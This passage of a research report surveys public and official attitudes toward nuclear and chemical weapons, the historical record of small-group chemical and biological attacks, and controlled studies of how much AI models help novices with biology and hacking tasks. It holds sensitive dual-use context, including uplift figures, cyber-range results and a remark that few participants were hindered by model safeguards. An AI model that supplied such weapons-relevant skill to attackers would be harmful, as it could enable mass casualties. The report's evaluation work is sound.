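*Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, in which Sagan and Valentino restate their findings, reports that changing the weapon from conventional to nuclear reduced the share of respondents choosing to bomb by 11 percentage points, a real but small aversion to nuclear weapons. Killing twenty times as many people reduced it by only another 8 points. *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*, in The National Interest, reports that about 59% would support a president who ordered either nuclear strike, including some who would not have chosen it themselves.

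The experiment offered only two options, both terrible, and respondents knew nobody would die because of their answer. In *The Stopping Power of Norms*, Carpenter and Montgomery (2020) repeated the central question with variations and found that Americans strongly believe it is wrong to target civilians. Support for the strike fell when they reminded respondents of the ethical and legal rules. They concluded, more optimistically, that a majority would probably oppose such an attack in real life. Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells also reduced support by vividly describing what a nuclear explosion does to civilians. In a real crisis the public would hear such arguments, but also those of a president who wanted its support, so neither kind of survey predicts very well how people would react.

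### Other countries

Sagan and Valentino later ran similar experiments with Janina Dill in the United States, Britain, France and Israel. A majority or near majority in each country would support a nuclear strike if it offered large enough advantages. Israelis were the most willing and the British the least.

*When Foreign Countries Push the Button* (Schwartz 2024) tested whether public approval of a nuclear strike depends on which country carries it out. In one of the four experiments, about 800 Americans read that the United States, France, Russia or Pakistan had destroyed an Islamic State atomic weapons laboratory with a nuclear bomb, killing 1,000 civilians. In another, about 900 Americans considered a strike by the United States or Israel that would kill 100,000 Iranians. Schwartz had predicted that people would judge an ally more harshly than their own government, but found no statistically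 significant difference. Americans were less willing to approve of nuclear strikes by countries that were neither allies nor partners, but they also disapproved more of conventional attacks by those countries, so they were objecting at least partly to who was attacking.

Most of these scenarios involve an enemy that cannot retaliate with nuclear weapons. Support for nuclear use is usually lower when the enemy can. Lauren Sukin found that majorities in the United States and South Korea opposed using nuclear weapons first against Russia or North Korea. But fear of retaliation could produce this result even without a norm against use.

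In *From Moscow With a Mushroom Cloud?*, Smetana and Onderco surveyed 1,507 Russians about a war with NATO in the Baltic states. Respondents were significantly more likely to disapprove of a nuclear strike than a conventional one. A follow-up after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and repeated nuclear threats found that opinion was largely stable, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *New Publication*. *Investigating the strength of the “nuclear taboo” after Russia’s invasion of Ukraine* (2026) repeated pre-invasion experiments in the United States, Britain, France, Israel and India with 13,200 participants.

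In the 24-country survey, some respondents' moral objection to nuclear use depended on the circumstances. Across the whole sample, 65% disagreed at least somewhat that nuclear use could be morally justified, but 53% would approve of the United States using nuclear weapons in response to a conventional attack on one of its allies. So at least 18% rejected nuclear use in general but accepted it in this case. The survey used online panels that matched each country's age and gender balance, so the figures for individual countries are approximate.

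### What officials say

We may learn little from surveys of the public about the few people who could order a nuclear strike. Several studies have found that officials are more averse to nuclear use than the public is. Public opinion could still matter if leaders take it into account.

*Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (Peace Research Center Prague, 2025) reports an experiment with 103 members of the British parliament, 420 American government employees and 406 British ones. Participants were asked to imagine being their leader's national security adviser. In the scenario, Iran had killed about 4,700 of their country's troops in an attack that included nerve agents. A limited nuclear strike had a high chance of destroying Iran's chemical stockpile, and a large conventional strike had a moderate chance. Some participants read that 81% of citizens would support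 a nuclear response, and others read that 81% would oppose it.

| Group | Would advise a nuclear strike if the public opposed it | If the public supported it |
|---|---|---|
| American government employees | 34% | 57% |
| British government employees | 26% | 42% |
| British parliamentarians | 19% | 35% |

The difference among parliamentarians narrowly missed statistical significance, probably because so few took part. In a second story, in which North Korea had already used nuclear weapons, public opinion had less effect, and only among the British government employees was it statistically significant. In a third, about a war between India and Pakistan, all three groups thought Indian nuclear retaliation more likely if the Indian public favoured it. Public support for nuclear use may therefore make a government's threats more credible, whatever its leaders privately intend.

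These results make the public surveys more relevant to policy but are not very reassuring about the taboo. A third of the American employees would have advised a nuclear strike despite overwhelming public opposition. The employees worked on policy, but researchers recruited them online and few would ever advise a president. Real advisers would have far more information and would bear responsibility for the outcome.

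### Chemical weapons

The law is stricter on chemical weapons than on nuclear ones. The 1925 Geneva Protocol prohibited their use in war, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also prohibits making or owning them. It has 193 members, and only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are outside it. Public opinion seems to match. *The lesser evil?*, an experiment with 2,350 people in the United States and Britain, found that participants were more averse to chemical strikes than to nuclear ones, even though they knew nuclear weapons were more destructive.

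In August 2013, Syria's government fired rockets filled with sarin, a nerve agent, into the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus, despite the norm against chemical weapons. The American government estimated that more than 1,400 people died, though other estimates were lower. President Barack Obama had warned a year earlier that chemical attacks would cross a "red line". He prepared to bomb Syria, then accepted a Russian proposal under which Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up its stockpile. Inspectors oversaw the destruction of about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals.

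The attacks continued, mostly with chlorine. Tobias Schneider and Theresa Lütkefend of the Global Public Policy Institute counted 336 chemical attacks in Syria by early 2019, most of them after Ghouta, and attributed about 98% to the government. After a sarin attack killed scores of people in Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian airbase. A year later chlorine killed 43 people in Douma, and American, British and French forces responded with more strikes. Reports of chemical attacks became rare after that. But the government had by then recaptured much of the territory where it had used chemical weapons, so the strikes may not have caused the decline.

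The Convention's members did strengthen its enforcement. In 2017 Russia vetoed an extension for the international team that had been identifying who carried out the attacks. In 2018 the members authorized the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty, to identify those responsible. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in 2023. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, Syria's new rulers let inspectors visit suspected sites.

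Compliance has not recovered as much. Britain accused Russia of poisoning a former spy in Salisbury with a nerve agent in 2018, and many governments expelled Russian diplomats. In 2024 the United States accused Russian troops in Ukraine of using chloropicrin, a choking agent, and tear gas, which the Convention forbids as a method of warfare. Dutch and German intelligence agencies reported in 2025 that such use had become widespread. Russia denies all this, which suggests that it still expects condemnation, but condemnation has not stopped it.

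### When norms hold

The nuclear norm has a clearer line than the chemical one, since any nuclear explosion in war would break it. Tannenwald stresses that people had to create that line and defend it. Governments were tempted to treat attacks with small nuclear weapons as ordinary, and opponents of the bomb insisted that every nuclear attack crossed the line. The chemical norm is easier to dispute because some chemicals also have peaceful or police uses. Syria could legally own chlorine because water plants need it, and police may use tear gas, though soldiers may not use it as a weapon.

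A nuclear attack would also be hard to hide, and only nine states could have supplied the bomb. Chemical attacks can be harder to confirm and attribute. In Ghouta, United Nations inspectors confirmed the use of sarin but had no mandate to say who had fired it, and Syria and Russia blamed the rebels. Chlorine disperses quickly, so inspectors who arrive weeks later may find little.

A violator suffers little from even a clear and proven violation unless it cares what its critics think or can do. Assad was fighting for survival and depended on Russia and Iran, which protected him, so Western disapproval mattered mainly when it came with missile strikes. Schwartz's experiments suggest this may be common because people tend to excuse in an ally what they condemn in others. A violator's allies, who have the most influence over it, may therefore be the least inclined to object.

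Other differences between nuclear and chemical weapons also discourage nuclear use, above all the scale of the damage and the danger of nuclear retaliation, so the contrast can't show how much of the restraint comes from the norm. Russia's behaviour in 2022 does suggest that it matters who objects. *What the Russian Public Thinks About the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Smetana and Onderco, 2024) cites reporting that in the second half of 2022 the American government believed Russia was on the brink of using a tactical nuclear weapon in Ukraine. That November, President Xi Jinping of China, on whose trade Russia increasingly depended, publicly opposed the use or threat of nuclear weapons. The American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, later said there was reason to believe that China had also warned Russia directly. Russia did not use a nuclear weapon, though it also had military reasons to hold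 back, including American threats of a severe response.

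## What small groups have done with dangerous means

Small groups escape most of the pressures that restrain states, and the evidence on how they behave comes mainly from chemical and biological weapons.

### The incident record

The most detailed public record comes from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, whose database covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) introduced a version with 517 events from 1990 to 2017. The database includes only deliberate events that involved actual, threatened or planned violence by people not directed by a state, and it leaves out purely criminal cases. Its coders rely on open sources and include plots that came to nothing. *A Global Picture of Non-State Actors and CBRN* (Ackerman, Binder and Iarocci, 2014) distinguishes plotting or pursuit, possession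 of a weapon, and attack.

The successor to that version, which Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, describes, has 593 events up to 2024.

| How far the event went | Events | Share of all events |
|---|---|---|
| Any recorded plot, pursuit, possession or attack | 593 | 100% |
| Attack or attempted attack | 284 | 48% |
| Attack in which the agent is known to have killed someone | 65 | 11% |

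Over 35 years, these weapons are known to have killed 546 people, or about 16 a year, and injured at least 5,845. The true totals are probably higher, because nobody has published enough about 28 of the attacks to count the deaths.

The 48% figure is a poor guide to how often a plot becomes an attack. Plotters who give up early are seldom noticed, which makes the rate look too high. An "attack" can also be minor. For example, all 22 events involving opponents of abortion count as attacks, and in the 1990s such activists mostly used a foul-smelling acid to make clinics unusable.

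Of the attacks, 83.5% involved chemicals. Only 28 were biological, and every biological attack since 2011 has used a toxin (a poison that a living thing produces) rather than a germ that can multiply. At least 43% of all attacks took place during an insurgency. Binder thinks researchers have wrongly grouped insurgents with terrorists, because large insurgent groups often have more money and a safer place to work. Al-Qaeda in Iraq was responsible for a surge of attacks in 2007, and its successor, Islamic State, for another between 2014 and 2017.

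Events have become rarer since about 2000, with no more than ten in any year after 2017. Over the same period, laboratory equipment became cheaper and the amount of technical information online grew greatly. If lack of access to information had been the main obstacle, the number of plots should have risen. But better policing may have hidden such an effect, and a novice can read a great deal without acquiring any practical skill.

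Criminals with no cause to promote have been surprisingly deadly. START's database of individuals, which goes back to 1932, includes twelve who each killed at least five people with such weapons. Together they killed 203. All twelve had criminal motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. Killing a dozen people with poison evidently doesn't require much scientific knowledge, but killing thousands is a different problem. The few who have tried to do that are better documented.

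### Four cases

In 1984 followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, who had built a commune in rural Oregon, wanted to win a county election. A small inner circle decided to make other residents too ill to vote. As a trial run they contaminated food in ten local restaurants with salmonella, and 751 people fell ill, though nobody died. The commune was able to do this because it had its own medical laboratory and a nurse to run it. Health officials did not recognise the outbreak as an attack until a year later, after Rajneesh had fallen out with the organisers and publicly accused them. The group did not carry out the attack planned for the election, apparently because it had given up hope of winning.

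Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday sect, had much larger ambitions. It had thousands of members, a lot of money and some trained scientists. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes its biological weapons programme as the most extensive of any non-state group, and as a failure. The sect released what it believed to be deadly bacteria and toxins several times in the early 1990s, but investigators know of no deaths from these releases.

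Aum had more success with the nerve agent sarin. *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 2016) describes three attacks within about a year. In March 1994 members tried to murder the leader of a rival sect, but their sprayer malfunctioned and contaminated them instead. In June they killed seven people in Matsumoto. On 20 March 1995 they released sarin on the Tokyo underground, killing thirteen people and injuring more than 5,500. Aum had made that batch in a hurry because it was expecting a police raid, and the haste probably saved many lives.

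Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, led the main study of Aum Shinrikyo, also titled *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), which draws on interviews with insiders. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig explained the difference between the sect's chemical and biological programmes by saying that a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe, whereas growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel". Aum's chief chemist had a master's degree in organic chemistry, while its biologists had little experience with the organisms they chose. In *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts*, Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016) put more of the blame on the leadership, which was capricious, prone to fantasy and constrained by its ideology.

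The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States and infected another seventeen. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, had sent them alone. Ivins had worked with anthrax for decades. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a scientific review later found that the laboratory evidence could not by itself prove where the spores came from. If the FBI is right, the attacker was one of the world's most skilled specialists, but he may not have wanted to kill many people. Investigators suspected that he hoped to revive support for an anthrax vaccine programme, and the first letters included advice to take penicillin.

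Al-Qaeda began pursuing biological weapons in the late 1990s. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) quotes al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, as writing that "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly saying how simple they were to make. Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara, had heard the same American warnings and wondered if they were a trick to waste terrorists' time. Al-Qaeda recruited a Pakistani microbiologist and then a Malaysian, Yazid Sufaat, who had a biology degree from California and spent several months in 2001 trying to grow anthrax near Kandahar, Afghanistan. The American invasion ended the work, and Malaysian police arrested Sufaat that December. There is no good evidence that al-Qaeda ever had a usable biological weapon, and the nineteen members who killed nearly 3,000 people in September 2001 used hijacked airliners.

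### Why so few have died

One explanation for the low toll is that hardly anyone wants mass death. The Rajneeshees wanted to win an election, and most violent groups want something from the public, such as territory or political change. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) points out that terrorist groups with close ties to local people rely on them for recruits, money and legitimacy, and would risk losing all three if they killed indiscriminately. Loners and cults that expect the end of the world don't have this worry, but few of either turn to these weapons.

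Another explanation is that the people who do want mass death cannot cause it. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist who interviewed former Soviet and American bioweapons scientists, has made the fullest case for this. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012), she argues that success depends on how a programme organises and manages its work, as well as on information, material and equipment. Much of the necessary skill is tacit knowledge, as it was at Los Alamos.

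In the Hear This Idea interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives examples of how hard the necessary skills are to acquire. When the Soviet Union set up a new bioweapons institute in the 1970s, it recruited excellent virologists and had experienced weapons scientists train them, but they still needed about five years to learn the work. American veterans told her that their own programme, which started with no such experience, took about two decades to understand its agents well enough. In a civilian case, a researcher from Belgium spent a year in New York learning one routine step in virus research. He mastered it there but could not repeat it at home, possibly because the water was different. Skill with one organism also transfers poorly to another, so a group that switches organisms after failing has to start again.

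Secrecy makes all this harder. A group that fears informers tends to choose loyal people over competent ones. South Africa's secret programme, for example, put a dentist in charge of one of its facilities. Such a group also tends to stop its members from talking to each other, so a person with a problem may never meet the colleague who could solve it. On this view, Aum's bad management came partly from being an illegal organisation, and another illegal group would probably have the same problem.

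Hymans, whose work on nuclear programmes reached similar conclusions, accepts most of this argument. But in his roundtable review of Ouagrham-Gormley's book, he objects that she judges the Soviet and American programmes largely by whether they produced weapons an army could use, which must be predictable and must not harm friendly troops. Someone who only wants to kill many people doesn't need that precision. In 1979 an accidental leak of anthrax from a Soviet plant killed dozens of people, and Hymans writes that it might have killed tens of thousands had the wind been blowing towards the town. Years later, Soviet scientists were still struggling to make a proper battlefield weapon. Hymans nonetheless dismisses the idea of a lone terrorist making a weapon of mass destruction in a basement as fantasy. The leak shows that mass death doesn't require a finished weapon, but it doesn't show that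 a small group could cause it, because the Soviet plant had the resources of a superpower.

The remaining explanation is that other weapons work better. Philip Egert, another of the book's reviewers, gives the example of the Mosul Dam in Iraq, which Islamic State held in 2014. He asks why the group would spend years on a germ weapon that might not work when a few thousand dollars' worth of explosives could destroy the dam and drown half a million people within days. But Islamic State didn't blow up the dam either. It was trying to govern the people downstream, so lack of intent would explain its restraint at least as well as the availability of better weapons.

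Attack statistics give the argument better support. Ouvry, a French maker of protective equipment, has analysed a global database of some 201,000 terrorist attacks over 49 years. Attackers used explosives in nearly half, firearms in 32%, chemicals in only 0.17%, and biological agents in just 36 cases. Binder also found 32 CBRN plots that the plotters themselves are known to have abandoned, and in at least twelve of these they went on to plan a conventional attack. One Islamic State cell in Sydney dropped a chemical plot in 2017 to try to bomb an airliner, then returned to chemicals when that failed. This suggests such plotters care more about whether a weapon will work than about what kind it is.

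### Why the record can't separate these explanations

The four cases fit the idea that few people are both willing and able to cause mass death. *Dark Speculation* (2025) attributes this idea to the writer Holden Karnofsky, who worries that AI could give willing people the skills they lack. The Rajneeshees and, if the FBI is right, Ivins carried out biological attacks but seem not to have wanted thousands of deaths. Aum and al-Qaeda did want mass deaths, but their biological weapons programs failed.

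However, four cases can't show how large either group is, and the incident data don't help much. Someone who would like to start an epidemic but thinks it's impossible never begins a plot, and so looks the same in the data as someone with no such wish. Someone who switches to a bomb may have preferred bombs all along or found biology too hard. George Tenet, then head of the CIA, later wrote that al-Zawahiri called off a cyanide attack on the New York subway in 2003 because al-Qaeda had something better in mind. Al-Zawahiri may have been confident in another plan, doubted the cyanide would work, or wanted to kill more people than it would have.

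If AI supplies skill and changes nothing else, its effect depends heavily on whether attacks have been rare because few people want to carry them out or because few are able to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people want to cause an epidemic and each has a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding in a given year. We would expect one attack every ten years. We would expect the same if only one person wanted to and had a one in ten chance. If AI then raised each person's chance to one in two, we would expect about 500 attacks in the next year in the first case and one every two years in the second. A long record without attacks is about equally likely in both cases, so we can't use it to tell which one we are in.

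The best evidence on intent comes from people who already have the skill. Many thousands of microbiologists could do more harm than Aum's biologists did, and hardly any have tried. Binder reports that sophisticated biological plots are extremely rare and come only from insiders with criminal motives. This is evidence that most people who could cause an epidemic don't want to. But microbiologists are not a random sample of people. They have trained for years among colleagues who would notice odd behaviour, and they have careers to lose. Selection probably made the nuclear conversion rate too high, but it probably makes the rate among scientists too low, because an AI model could give the skill to people whom no laboratory would employ.

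AI may also supply only part of the missing skill. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) uses the sociologist Harry Collins's division of tacit knowledge into weak, somatic and communal forms. Weak tacit knowledge is what people could write down but usually don't, and a chatbot can probably provide much of it. Somatic knowledge is in the hands and senses, and communal knowledge belongs to a team that has worked together. Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that a machine could replace either. She notes that inspectors found centrifuge equipment that Iraq and Libya had bought still in its crates because nobody there knew how to use it. Her doubts are reasonable but rest on programmes that ended decades ago, and researchers have since begun controlled trials of how much AI helps novices in the laboratory. Even if AI completely replaced expertise, a group would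 still have to get materials and stay hidden.

If the toll is low mainly because simpler weapons are available, AI could matter less than either imaginary world suggests, because a terrorist who can already kill with a truck or a rifle has little use for better help with biology. But this applies only to attackers with limited aims. The few people who want to cause deaths on the scale of an epidemic have no simpler weapon that could do it.

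### Weapons that many people use

Dangerous technology usually gets used. Firearms, homemade bombs, small armed drones and ransomware have all spread widely, and people use them routinely. The table compares them with the weapons that have mostly gone unused. Its entries are rough judgements about typical cases.

| Weapon | Cost to the attacker | Chance of escaping punishment | Profit | Usual harm from one attack |
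|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firearm | Hundreds of dollars | Varies greatly by country | Sometimes, through robbery or extortion | One or a few people shot |
| Homemade bomb | Often hundreds of dollars | Fair in a war, poor elsewhere | Rare | A few deaths, occasionally over a hundred |
| Small armed drone | Hundreds of dollars | Good, since the operator is far away | Rare outside organised crime | One or a few people, or a vehicle |
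| Ransomware | Low for those who rent the software | Good in a country that tolerates it | Often high | Lost money and disrupted services |
| Chemical weapon, small group | From very little to millions | Poor to fair | Rare | Usually no deaths |
| Biological weapon, small group | Mainly years of skilled work | Fair, since illness appears later | Almost none | Usually no deaths, but potentially very many |
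| Nuclear weapon, state | Billions of dollars | Very poor | None | Tens of thousands of deaths or more |

Firearms show that a widely held capability can cause great harm even when few of the people who have it misuse it. The Small Arms Survey, a research project in Geneva, estimated that civilians owned about 857 million guns at the end of 2017. There were roughly 160,000 gun homicides worldwide in 2016, or about one for every 5,000 civilian guns. By that measure, very few owners use their guns to kill, but the homicides in that one year killed nearly 300 times as many people as all the chemical and biological attacks in START's main database did in 35 years.

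A low price clearly helps a weapon spread, as it has with drones. Islamic State was dropping grenades from shop-bought drones by early 2017. Since then, Russia and Ukraine have fired cheap drones at each other in enormous numbers, and Mexican drug gangs have started using them too. But a low price isn't enough, because some poisonous industrial chemicals are also cheap and attackers seldom choose them. Al-Qaeda in Iraq added chlorine to its truck bombs in 2007, but stopped within months after finding that the explosives caused most of the deaths. Bombs are more reliable, and their makers can test them beforehand. In April 1995, a month after Aum's attack in Tokyo, an American extremist with one main accomplice and very little money killed 168 people in Oklahoma City with a truck bomb, more than eight times as many as Aum's sarin killed in Matsumoto and Tokyo together.

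Deniability seems to matter less than one might expect. Suicide bombers don't try to escape, and many armed groups claim their attacks for publicity. Almost nobody uses biological weapons, though they are among the easiest to use secretly. The Rajneeshees' attack, for example, went undiscovered for a year. Ransomware gangs need to avoid prison, but they do so largely by living in countries such as Russia that rarely prosecute them. Their attacks have continued even though investigators have publicly named many of their members.

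Profit makes a much larger difference, because it attracts people with no grievance and pays for the next attack. Victims paid ransomware gangs more than $1 billion in 2023, according to Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency. The money also created a market in skill, in which developers rent their software to "affiliates" who carry out the attacks and hand over a share of the ransom. Criminals no longer need to be able to write the software themselves. This is the closest case in the record to removing the skill barrier without changing motives, and the number of attackers grew. But a great many people already wanted the money, and there is no comparable demand for epidemics. Some groups use even chemical weapons when it serves a business purpose. Between 2015 and 2017, a criminal group in Hawaii released a choking chemical in nightclubs five times, and Binder notes that such attacks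 on the public are often meant to hurt a business rival.

People seem less likely to use a weapon the more harm it does. Most people who use violence want a limited result, such as a dead rival or a paid ransom, and a weapon that kills indiscriminately is poorly suited to that. More harmful attacks also provoke a stronger response. In 2021 the ransomware gang DarkSide attacked the company that runs the Colonial Pipeline, causing fuel shortages in the eastern United States. The gang then announced that it wanted money and not trouble for society, and within days it said it was closing down. But the most destructive weapons are also the hardest to make, and seven kinds of weapon are far too few to separate the effects of harm, cost and profit. The evidence best fits a pattern in which people use a dangerous tool when it reliably does something many of them already want done.

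Ransomware is also the only one of these weapons that an attacker can copy for free, which helped it spread quickly in 2017. That April an unknown group published hacking tools that it had stolen from the US National Security Agency. Four weeks later a program called WannaCry used one of them to lock computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. Western governments blamed North Korea. In June, attackers whom the same governments identified as Russian military intelligence used the tool again in NotPetya, a program that looked like ransomware but could not restore the files. It caused an estimated $10 billion of damage, much of it to companies that had nothing to do with Ukraine, its apparent target. In March, before the tools were published, Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw that both programs exploited, but many organisations had not installed it.

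## Experiments on what AI access adds, and how fast it spreads

An experiment can measure how much of a small group's missing skill an AI model could supply, which the history of such groups can't show. In an uplift study, researchers give people a task, let only some of them use AI, and compare the results.

### How an uplift study works

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend at least three conditions: people with ordinary tools such as a search engine, people who also have AI, and AI working alone. They measure uplift as a ratio:

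*U* = performance of people with AI / performance of people without it

A ratio of 1 means that AI added nothing. If AI alone does as well as people with AI, the people were probably just passing on its answers. The ratio is infinite if someone with AI succeeds and nobody in the control group does. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning that AI has made a new kind of harm possible, but in a small study it could also mean that the control group was unlucky.

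Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they choose a harmless task that needs similar skills. The test can overstate how much AI would help a real attacker, because the task usually leaves out several stages at which real plots have failed, such as getting materials, staying hidden and releasing the agent. It can also understate the help, because a determined attacker may have more time than a volunteer and more practice with AI.

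Small studies also miss real effects. Vaccaro and colleagues think overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, so they want studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter for safety, for example a fivefold one. Few studies have come close to that standard.

### From written plans to the laboratory

The first well-known studies, which RAND and OpenAI published in January 2024, tested only written work. RAND had some teams plan a biological attack with a chatbot and others without one, and expert judges found no significant difference between the plans. OpenAI gave 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students questions about creating a biological threat. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

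Later models appeared to help more. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists uplift ratios of 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for the larger Claude Opus 4, both 2025 models from Anthropic. But company trials of this kind have typically had only eight to ten participants.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on biology questions and computing tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some had only the internet, while others could also use models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose about three and a half times.

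The novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four question sets both groups answered, though the experts had no AI and at most half an hour per question. AI alone often scored higher than the novices using it, so many of them would have done better by copying its answers. In one task set AI made no clear difference, perhaps because Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the key scientific paper. If so, part of AI's benefit in the other sets came from helping novices find the right source. Nearly 90% of those using AI reported no difficulty with the models' safeguards.

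Growing something in a laboratory takes much more than answering questions. The earliest laboratory trials, including the Los Alamos pilot in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), had ten participants or fewer. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a much larger trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI. Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together modelled the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

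The main outcome was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | One-sided *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Grew cells, among those who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

*P* is the chance of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference. For the main outcome, the ratio between the groups was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI making no difference, lowering a novice's chance of success, or more than doubling it. However, it makes a fivefold uplift unlikely for these tasks and models.

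The uncertainty is so wide because far fewer people succeeded than experts and skilled forecasters had predicted (12% without AI and 27% with it). Hong and colleagues therefore combined all five tasks in a statistical model, after they had seen the results. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. The group with AI was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. An attacker with more than eight weeks might turn that lead into more completed tasks, but the trial was too short to tell.

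In the chat records, the models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for the DNA task they often recommended the wrong sequences and materials, errors a novice couldn't easily spot. This may help explain why AI helped so little. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits the idea that some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. However, over half the participants without AI managed to grow cells, a task experts had expected to be hard because people normally learn it from a mentor. Untrained people can evidently pick up some tacit skills without a teacher, although ordinary cells are much safer and more tolerant of mistakes than a dangerous pathogen.

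The tasks were also easier than a real project. Participants didn't have to set up a laboratory or buy anything, and Hong and colleagues had simplified the DNA work.

### How far models have moved since

Both larger trials tested models from around the middle of 2025, so neither is a good guide to the best models of December 2026. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one capability index, on which o3 scored 147. In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a record 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. That 27-point gain is more than three times the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The index measures general ability, so it can't show how many more novices would now finish the laboratory tasks.

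Evidence from biology supports the same conclusion. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that leading models match or exceed human experts on a set of tasks that combine biology with software. In one demonstration, an OpenAI model from 2025 wrote instructions that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA. If robots can do more of the handling, a novice's lack of manual skill will matter less. But the robots are expensive, and a buyer has to explain what they are for. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, concludes from the two larger trials that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

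Newer trials have not closed this gap. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial in which 20 novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, ten using Reflection's new Beam model and ten using the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3. The trial included no laboratory work and was too small for statistical conclusions. The control group also had AI because Reflection wanted to know what releasing Beam would add to the models people could already download. That is a reasonable question for one developer, but if every developer compares its model only with the one before, each release can look nearly harmless while the total uplift over a search engine keeps growing.

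### Cyberattacks

In an early trial in 2024, Meta tested whether its Llama 3 model helped people hack. It had 62 employees, half of them novices, attempt one simulated attack with only the internet and then a different one with the internet and AI. Neither novices nor experts improved significantly with AI. The design was weak because everyone used AI second, so practice could have looked like a benefit from AI, or a harder second challenge could have hidden one.

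Human trials are less important for cyberattacks than for biology because a model can carry out much of a cyberattack by itself. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore tests models alone. It uses short tasks that each need one skill, and "ranges", simulated networks that a model must break into step by step. One range has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched a leading closed model up to step 11 and then stalled. The ranges have no defenders watching for intruders, so the results probably overstate what a model could do against a well-guarded network.

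According to The Decoder, Lyptus Research measures the hacking tasks that AI models can complete by how long a human would need to do them. That length grew from 30 seconds in 2019 to about three hours in early 2026, and has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Lyptus also estimated that open models were about 5.7 months behind closed ones, so at any given time they could handle tasks roughly half as long.

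These tests show what a model can do for someone with no hacking skill who can set it up and choose a target, but not how much it would speed up an experienced hacker's work. That speedup may matter more for the most damaging attacks.

### Measuring the diffusion lag

Researchers measure the diffusion lag by taking the best open-weight model and finding when a closed model first performed as well. Because models have been tested on different benchmarks, researchers first need to put the results on a common scale.

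For cybersecurity, Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a special version of Epoch's index. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the formula behind it:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the difficulty of a test, and *α* is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. When *C* equals *D*, the predicted score is 50%. Epoch finds the value of *C* that best fits a model's actual scores, including those on 34 cybersecurity tests that its general index leaves out. It then rescales the values of *C* so that GPT-5's is 150.

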